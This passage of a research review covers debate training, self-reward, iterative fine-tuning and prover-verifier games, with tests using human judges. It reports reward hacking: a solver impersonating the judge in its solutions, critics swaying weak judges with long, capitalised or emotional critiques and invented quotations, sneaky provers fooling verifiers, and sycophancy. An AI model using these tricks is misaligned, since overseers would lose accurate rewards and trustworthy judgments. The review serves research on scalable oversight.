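When ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.02, which is close to what they measured on questions with a correct majority, unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) give an M of 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.02 with 25,600. Errors as closely aligned as the correct gradients give 0.35 and 0.30, respectively. Extra data therefore removes most of the effect of unrelated errors but little of the effect of aligned ones. In their main model, errors from majority votes were 30 to 60 times less aligned than the correct gradients.

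Their training runs lasted only about 20 steps, far short of the point where Shafayat and colleagues' models began to fail, so the results don't contradict each other. But the runs already showed small signs of trouble. The gap between the vote reward and the true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points when votes supplied the reward, but stayed at 9 or 10 points when correct answers did. Across nine consecutive steps, the errors also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

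The size of the benefit depends on how testers measure accuracy. When the model had one attempt at each of 500 maths problems, Wilson and colleagues found that training on votes raised accuracy by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on correct answers. When they scored the majority answer from 64 attempts, as mentioned earlier, votes helped far less than correct answers. Training on votes mainly taught the model to give, on its first try, an answer it would already have reached by voting.

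Average accuracy can hide losses. In another study that *Checking the Checkers* covers, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that self-derived rewards improved Qwen models on outside tests in maths and science, but not on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama models didn't benefit in any of the three subjects, though one model did after more pretraining on maths and training on worked reasoning.

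They also found that a fast-rising reward is a bad sign. In a related experiment with correct rewards but only eight training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach nearly its maximum reward, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B took 55 steps to reach nearly its maximum and had gained 10.8 points, apparently because it was memorising the problems.

A small amount of outside checking can help a lot. In one experiment in the October review, a majority answer counted only if it passed a proof check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Average scores on nine benchmarks then matched those from training on correct answers (35.40 and 35.56 for one model). In another experiment, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

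### Training repeatedly on one's own outputs

Self-reward might also be dangerous simply because any model that keeps learning from its own text could come to exaggerate its quirks. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this without self-scoring in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or contempt for humanity, and then trained each generation on the outputs of the one before. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its rating in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above its initial rating.

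When the models only imitated earlier outputs, traits mostly stayed constant or faded. Traits grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. In one chat experiment, the trait grew stronger with 24 initial examples of it but faded with 26. In these trials, each generation started from the original model and inherited only the text.

With DPO, by contrast, some traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each generation continued from the previous one's weights and learned to prefer that model's answers to the original model's. This growth mostly stopped when every generation started again from the original weights. Yuan and colleagues' loop also carries its weights forward and trains on preferences among its own answers, but the winning answer depends on the score, whereas the newest model's answers always won in Roe and colleagues' experiment. A judge with a steady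 preference for some trait could have a similar effect, and starting each round from the original weights would be a simple way to test for it.

The DPO runs also give a small example of what an outside judge can miss. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for coherence as well as for the trait, and in a representative run its coherence rating fell only slightly. By the fourth generation, however, average sentence length had fallen sharply and the text had become a series of short, repetitive statements, a change that character counts showed more clearly than the judge's ratings did.

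## Debate training checked by ground truth and by other judges

Debate training gives a model an opponent, a copy of itself, to point out its mistakes, unlike training on the model's own scores or votes. The copies are meant to expose errors that the judge, usually a weaker model, would miss alone. But the reward still comes from the judge, so the debaters may instead learn tricks that work on that judge.

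Researchers use two main forms of debate training. In one, they assign each debater an answer to defend, as Arnesen and colleagues did with their short stories. In the other, one copy of the model, the solver, writes its own answer and a second copy, the critic, attacks it.

### Winning, judging and answering correctly

Studies of debate training can measure how often a debater wins, how often the judge's verdict is right, and how often the solver's answers are correct. The third measure, answer accuracy, is meaningless when researchers assign the answers.

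A debater's win rate against its old self can rise without the judge becoming more accurate. Suppose that between equally skilled debaters the judge favours the correct side by 3 to 1, so it is right 75% of the time. Training then gives the debater a forceful style that multiplies its odds of winning by 4, whichever side it defends. Against its old self, its odds are 12 to 1 when it defends the correct answer and 4 to 3 when it defends the wrong one, so it wins about 75% of debates overall. When it debates a copy of itself, the effects of the style cancel out and the judge is still right 75% of the time.

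With a solver and a critic, all three measures can move in different directions. These figures are invented:

| | Answer accuracy | Correct answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Solver's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% | 84% |
| After the solver learns to fool the judge | 65% | 95% | 80% | 90% | 69% |
| After the critic learns to fool the judge | 80% | 40% | 5% | 33% | 51% |

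Answers can still improve when the critic fools the judge, even though the judge's verdicts are barely more accurate than chance. Training compares several answers to the same question, so it depends on how much more often the judge accepts a correct answer than a wrong one. That difference is 35 percentage points when the critic fools the judge. When the solver fools the judge, it is only 15 points, so correct answers get little extra reward.

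### A first gain in judge accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained it on debates by people and GPT-4, and then trained it on its own debates with a form of DPO that also takes account of how much better one speech is than the other. If r₀ and r₁ are the judge's average final confidence in the debater after each of two speeches, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

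σ( γ · (r₀ − r₁) )

With their γ of 7, confidences of 80% and 60% give a target of about 80%.

The debater's win rate rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions. The win rate estimates how often a checkpoint would beat an average opponent from the same set of checkpoints. To measure judge accuracy, the researchers had each checkpoint debate a copy of itself and compared the judge's verdict with an answer key that was not used in the debaters' reward. The accuracy gain is therefore better evidence than the win rate that debate helps a judge find the truth.

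Four points is about 17 questions. The paper reports a p-value below one in a million, which is too small to come from one verdict per question, so the calculation presumably counts several debates on each question. Debates on the same question tend to have the same outcome, so treating them as independent would overstate the certainty.

For comparison, the researchers trained a consultant, a model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. Training made the consultant more persuasive: the judge sided with it about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

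To test whether these skills depended on the training judge, Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, judge the same models. Across checkpoints, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters learned arguments that work on more than one judge, while the consultants learned some that work mainly on the judge used in training.

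The correlation of 0.98 measures how closely the win rates under the two judges moved together, not how much of the gain carried over. It could have been just as high if the win rate had risen in step under both judges, but by 36 points under the training judge and only 4 under GPT-4o. Each correlation also uses only a few checkpoints from the last round of training. With six checkpoints, for example, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.82 to nearly 1 for the debaters and from −0.51 to 0.93 for the consultants. The consultants' win rate varied over a much narrower range, which lowers a correlation when the measurements are noisy. OpenAI made both judges, so they may share weaknesses.

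The speeches offer some support for the researchers' interpretation. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it did before self-play. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that change was barely significant. Nearly all the quotations in the consultant's second speech repeated those in its first.

Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right in

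- 68% of cases after hearing one consultant,
- 72% after hearing a consultant for each side separately and averaging the two verdicts,
- 75% after reading both consultants together,
- 77% after reading a debate.

Access to both sides therefore accounts for 7 points of the 9-point difference between one consultant and a debate, and at most 2 can come from the debaters answering each other. The judge was equally accurate with one-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, and two-turn debates.

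### Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment

Because Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, their study couldn't show whether debate training improves a model's own answers. In August 2026 a Google DeepMind team tested this on mathematics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use the abbreviation for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training on a model judge's scores. Each debate has four steps:

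1. The solver reasons privately about a competition-style problem, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.

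The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The solver began slightly below that and soon passed it, so a weaker model judged a stronger one for most of the training. In a baseline, the solver trained against the same judge without a critic. In another run, a program rewarded correct final answers, which gives a rough ceiling. Otherwise the researchers used the known answers only for evaluation.

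They measured the quality of the judging with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge therefore can't raise its MCC by approving answers indiscriminately, though it can raise its self-reward fidelity that way. In the table of invented numbers, the MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.24 when the solver fools the judge and to 0.30 when the critic does.

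Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training. MCC could also fall because a better solver makes subtler mistakes, so it is most informative when read alongside answer accuracy.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the MCC declined and answer accuracy fell from an early peak. The solver had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and answer accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

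### Where the 45% comes from

The abstract says that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the run that rewarded correct answers. The calculation is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The improvement at the peak is about 2 percentage points, and the estimate that debate recovered 45% of the gap depends on three uncertain numbers. The baseline pools three runs, the debate figure pools four runs with somewhat different settings, and the ceiling comes from one run. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its reported interval, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

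The peak accuracies are also not strictly held out, because the researchers picked each run's best step by its accuracy on the validation problems and then reported accuracy on those same problems. This inflates every peak a little, and probably debate's the most, since more steps on its long plateau could score high by chance.

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody could tell when to stop training the baseline. But slower training may explain part of this stability. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver may have learned at about an eighth of the baseline's pace. At that pace, the baseline might not have reached its worst behaviour before the run ended. Slower training alone wouldn't explain debate's higher peak, though. Running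 the baseline at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of debate from the effect of slower training.

The researchers also used cross-play to check that the two roles were improving, pairing each solver and critic with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, with no clear cycling after that. Comparing nearby checkpoints can't rule out a slower cycle, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed, but the steady answer accuracy makes such a cycle less likely to matter for the solver.

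### How the critic exploited the judge

These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge found long critiques convincing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that answer accuracy collapsed in those runs. The solver probably had little to learn from because the outcome was almost always the same.

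The main runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised it for writing more. That kept the game balanced, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues now expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless researchers restrict the players. The answer key showed that the unrestricted runs had failed and the limited ones had worked.

Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was always higher when the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, whichever prompt it had, and it raised quibbles about a problem's wording alongside real gaps in the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in principle, because they would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare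 the critic to a lawyer whose job is to make the strongest case. They are less happy with its arguments, which relied partly on bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws.

A further experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. When they rewarded the critic for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly.

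Letting the solver reply to the critic can help when the judge is very weak. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Judge quality then held up best when the solver could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With rebuttals, answer accuracy nearly matched that of debates with the normal judge. However, the arguments were often poor, as the critic invented quotations and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations.

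### Why the 2026 studies disagree

A concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss had a similar design but a less reassuring result. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its weaker judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Answer accuracy rose, and with this judge it rose more in debate than without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct answers, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve the solution in the first and condemn it in the second, after the solver's final chance to reply. Answers improved while judging got worse, as in the last row of the invented table. The published curves come from one random seed.

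Part of the disagreement probably comes from the length of the critiques. The concurrent study allowed up to 768 tokens a turn, several times the longest critique in Google DeepMind's main runs. Both teams saw the critic overpower the judge when critiques could be long.

The baselines also differed. In the concurrent study, the solver trained without a critic kept improving, so there was no collapse for debate to prevent. Kenton and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its test set, and they think the other team shortened the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. If so, some of the gain in answer accuracy may come from learning to reason more briefly.

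A second disagreement is over whether the critic needs training at all. In Google DeepMind's preliminary experiments, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which takes about 52,500 model calls. They then simulated stronger players by selecting the samples that the judge scored highest for that player. If a player picks the best of n random draws from a pool of N, the sample ranked k from the bottom is its choice with probability

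(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 samples and 10 draws, the top sample is the choice 18% of the time.

On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its answer accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss in accuracy. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of using ordinary ones made almost no further difference on the programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Rebuttals helped with the programming problems and puzzles but hurt with the proofs. The main tests covered only 28 questions, and the researchers say they can't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

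An ordinary critic may have been enough because the solver's answers were selected from samples instead of being improved through training. Selection treats each question separately, so the solver can't discover a trick on one question and reuse it on the others, the way the Google DeepMind baseline did when it learned to impersonate the judge. An untrained critic may cope with ordinary errors but fail once the solver has learned what the critic overlooks. Training one solver against a frozen critic and another against a critic that learns, with the same judge, problems and learning rate, would test this directly.

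Whether a critic helps also depends on how it compares with the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of untrained models on programs and visual puzzles with known answers. They scored the judge with macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", F1 combines the share of such verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers that receive one. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "incorrect". Compared with hearing only the solver defend its answer, debate changed the judge's score as follows:

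| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 |

With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique. Among the correct verdicts that were reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the work in 67% to 82% of those made without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of those made with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, especially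 because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking always occurred together.

The rule does fit the concurrent study, where debate lost its clear advantage when the judge was the same model as the debaters. But Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the solver, and they did not train it. Their gains came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, with little change in how often it rejected correct ones. A critic rewarded only for rejections has a reason to attack correct answers too, so the good behaviour of an untrained critic is weak evidence of how it would behave after training.

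A much smaller experiment failed altogether. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in a more elaborate game, where one player splits a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. In theory, a player gains nothing by hiding a mistake in a claim that is hard to check, but the trained players settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that scale is not the only problem, but a model this small may be unable to play the game well. Their result is better evidence that the theoretical guarantee doesn't automatically hold in practice than that this kind of debate can't work.

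### Checking debate without an answer key

Google DeepMind's main result relies on known answers, and no second judge rescored the solutions, so it is unclear whether another judge would have detected the baseline's decline. New problems alone would not have revealed the decline, because the baseline's reward also rose on problems outside its training set. The gap in reward between training and validation problems was smaller with the model judge than when a program rewarded correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

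For subjects without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for ground truth. Researchers could first test this in mathematics by having the stronger judge rescore saved solutions from the baseline and checking whether its scores fall when answer accuracy falls. If the scores kept rising, the solutions that misled the first judge would have misled the stronger one too. Researchers also can't assume that what helps one kind of judge will help another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on weaker models.

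## Tests with human partners and human judges

People do not share weights or training data with the model under test, so a private convention between two copies of the model should fail with them, as should a trick that works only on model judges. People can test a self-play gain as partners, judges or attackers. In one competition, people acted as attackers, and OpenAI later used their attacks to test GPT-5.6.

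The main difficulty is the number of observations needed. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in human judges' accuracy from 60% to 70% requires about 350 judgments of the old model and 350 of the new one. Detecting a rise to 65% requires about 1,500 of each. These figures assume independent judgments, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, as do the errors of different model judges, so the formula given earlier for model judges applies here too. If answers from the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, then 1,200 answers, 20 from each person, are equivalent to only about 600 independent ones.

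The results also depend on how skilled the people are and how much time they have. Unlike a frozen model, people learn and get tired during a test.

### Negotiating with people

Liao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with human partners before and after self-play. In their game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only what the items are worth to itself. After exchanging messages, each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists add up exactly to the whole collection, the players score their items; otherwise, both get zero.

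If X is the value of a player's own items and Y the value of the partner's, the player's reward is

X + λ · Y

When λ is 0, the game is semi-competitive, since the players want different things but need a deal. The game is fully cooperative when λ is 1 and strictly competitive when λ is −1.

In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. They ran up to ten rounds. For the human tests, they invited 60 screened workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played 1,175 games and earned a bonus for each point. An efficient deal, in the last column below, is one in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

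| Version | Partner | Score before | Score after | Agreement before | Agreement after ten rounds | Efficient deals after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | Copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% | 46.0% |
| Semi-competitive | Person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% | 49.0% |
| Cooperative | Copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| Cooperative | Person | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% | 38.0% |

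Most of the improvement in self-play carried over to games with people. Measured in points, the gain with people was 76% of the self-play gain in the semi-competitive game and 61% in the cooperative one. Scores rose by a factor of 14 to 17 in self-play and only 2.5 to 6 with people, but these ratios depend heavily on the starting scores. In the cooperative game, people could steer even the untrained model towards a valid deal, so it started at 4.6 with them.

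Training mainly improved the model's ability to reach an agreement. In semi-competitive games with people, the agreement rate rose almost sixfold, but the average score in games that ended in agreement rose only from about 6.0 to 6.4. Liao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from correlations. Among human games that ended in agreement, later checkpoints scored no higher than earlier ones (a correlation of −0.04). In self-play the correlation was 0.34, so copies of the model got better at bargaining with each other, but that improvement did not carry over to games with people.

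The cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 and had fallen by the tenth round, when only 64% of these games ended in agreement. Since the best possible average is 15, the score in that round can't have been much above 9.6. The models had begun to write much longer messages, which people sometimes failed to read in full. The percentages for human games are consistent with samples of about 50 games each, with standard errors of up to 7 points. That is too few games to rank neighbouring checkpoints, but enough to establish a gap as large as the one between 89.6% and 38.0% efficient deals.

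In a control experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 300 games played by GPT-4 raised its cooperative score with people to 11.0, and self-play on top of that raised it only to 11.7. In the semi-competitive game, two rounds of self-play after the same kind of fine-tuning raised the score with people from 4.2 to 5.8. A third round cut it to 3.6, but the score against a copy of the model fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, so tests without people would not have shown the large drop.

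In the strictly competitive version, about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal, because the model had learned a private convention. Suppose the players agree that A takes the books and B takes the hats and the ball. Each should then list their own share, but the trained model learned to list the other player's. When two copies of the model do this, the lists still add up to the whole collection, so the game counts as an agreement. A person lists their own share, so when the model plays a person, both ask for the same items and score zero. Liao and colleagues explain that few self-play games in this version produced a valid deal, so the fine-tuning data came from a small number of successes, some of them reached in this way.

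Newer models can probably already do much of what GPT-3.5 learned from self-play. *PieArena* (2026) tests negotiation between copies of a model, between different models, and between models and trained human negotiators. In one of its scenarios, copies of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created more joint value than pairs of people did, without added tools or scaffolding. But this result compares pairs of models with pairs of people, so it doesn't show that the models would create as much value with a human partner. It also compares finished models, not one model before and after self-play training.

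### Solutions written for a small verifier

People can also check a model's work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, wanted a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems to be easy to check. They trained one large model, the prover, in two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convincing. As the sneaky prover, it earns them for solutions that are wrong and convincing. The judge of what is convincing is a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. Each round has two steps:

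1. A new verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier provers.
2. A new prover trains in both roles against that verifier, which stays frozen.

The researchers knew the correct answers, so the reward never depended solely on the verifier's output. They also tested the verifiers by training exploiters, which were new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful prover. The exploiters took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds, although they could still exploit those of the main size until the fourth round. When the verifiers were ten times larger, the exploiters found no way to fool those from after the initial round within 8,000 steps.

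Seventy-five people judged whether solutions were correct and had 45 seconds for each one. They made 15,983 judgments, and the researchers limited each person to four hours of work to reduce learning and fatigue. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same model only to get the right answer. Its maths improved the most, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them.

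With the verifier, people judged solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, they judged the trained model's solutions about as well as the untrained model's, although the trained model was much better at maths. The game therefore kept solutions readable as the model improved, unlike ordinary training. However, the trained model was less accurate than the baseline, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

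This is good evidence that training against a small model can help people, within limits. The test left out about a third of the problems in each round because the model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and a much smaller one made training unstable. Most of the judges could also have solved the grade-school maths problems themselves with more time.

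The claim that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker, because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain why their accuracy fell, though practice can't, since it should have made them better.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) presents a later method meant to avoid the legibility tax. A solver trains only to be correct, and a separate translator rewrites its solution in a form that a less capable model can easily check. The paper reports stable training without a loss of accuracy. Showing that the method also helps people would require a test like the one Kirchner and colleagues ran.

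### When answers only look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that ordinary training on human feedback, without self-play, had the opposite effect. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used a reward model trained on human judgments of similar answers and, in a second run, one trained on general human preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest unit tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot.

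They then gave 35 readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program, about 150 hours of work in all. After training, correctness barely changed, but people approved more of the output. The right-hand columns show how often people approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
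|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the programming result. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

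These numbers are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They fixed one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. Their full critique also describes problems in the other set-ups, which they did not rerun. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how ordinary training affects human judgment.

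The critics do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Lambert gives the example of GPT-4o, a deployed model that became extremely sycophantic after an update in April 2025. It responded with admiration when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. This example shows a model learning to please, but does not measure whether people became worse at spotting its errors.

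Wen and colleagues' design is still useful because it measures approval and correctness separately. Their evaluators supplied no rewards, but one of their reward models had learned from other people's preferences. If most people find the same kinds of bad argument convincing, new judges will share the weaknesses of the people whose preferences trained the reward model and will approve the same bad arguments. In that case, only an answer key can reveal the problem.

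### People as judges of debates

Two studies have tested whether debate helps people judge disputed facts. In both, the researchers prompted existing models to debate rather than training them by self-play. The results therefore don't show whether debate training makes the debates more helpful.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. The 448 debates and 448 consultancies took about 11 minutes each, or roughly 160 hours of judging in total.

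Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, which could be chance (p = 0.2). Debate helped the mainstream group mainly by protecting them from bad arguments. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

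The judges remained overconfident. The study measures this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always stated 50% would score 0.25, and someone who was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% would score 0.21. So even after a debate, judges' confidence gave little indication of which of their answers were right.

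Carro and colleagues published a larger experiment in October 2026 with 507 participants, using copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. The claims concerned unfamiliar science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each participant saw one debate or consultancy and chose between two statements before and after it.

In the main debate condition, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), with 19 people switching to the right answer and 4 away from it. In consultancy, 16 of 80 people switched to the right answer and 18 away from it. When people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, an increase not distinguishable from chance.

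The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%. Another 232 people answered before and after reading a debate, as the first stage of a group discussion. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about 10 points. The discussions added little. The study's highest accuracy, 65.3%, came from groups of three whose votes the researchers combined afterwards, weighted by confidence. That figure reuses the same people's answers, so it is not independent evidence that debate works.

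### Can a weak model stand in for a person?

Model judges are much cheaper than people, so researchers would like to use them as substitutes, both to supply rewards and to test the result. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges. These are the accuracies for models that received no instructions about what to believe, next to the pooled human figures:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
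|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The paper's title calls these models weaker, meaning weaker than the debater. All except Gemma ended up far more accurate than the people. Most of the models already knew the facts, so they had less to gain from a debate, which could explain a small improvement but not a decline. Gemma's declines and GPT-5.2's gain are statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline is borderline (p = 0.068).

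The researchers also told the models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, to make their position more like people's. Average accuracy then started near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points, about as much as people, and GPT-4o gained 7, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5. Gemini's similarity to people was superficial, because among judges who started with a false general belief, people in the main debate condition went from 20.0% to 44.4%, while Gemini went from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models may also have been following the instruction to hold a belief instead of weighing the arguments.

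An accurate model judge can still be a poor substitute for a human one. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates and agreed with the human judge's verdict 67.9% of the time. Two judges as accurate as GPT-4o and the humans, but with independent verdicts, would agree about 58% of the time, so GPT-4o reproduced some of how people judge, but not much. When Rahman and colleagues gave it the age, politics and beliefs of a particular participant, its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with people fell slightly, to 66.1%.

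Using more model judges doesn't solve the problem either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in even when they were right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas.

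For debate training, the October result means that a gain in a model judge's accuracy is weak evidence that people would gain too, and the lack of a gain is weak evidence that they would not. If a judge like Gemma, which debates made less accurate, provided the reward, it could favour misleading arguments that people would have resisted. The result does not rule out weak judges. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier was far smaller than the prover, yet training against it helped people. But that verifier had learned from labelled solutions, including ones written to fool it, whereas Carro and colleagues used ready-made models.

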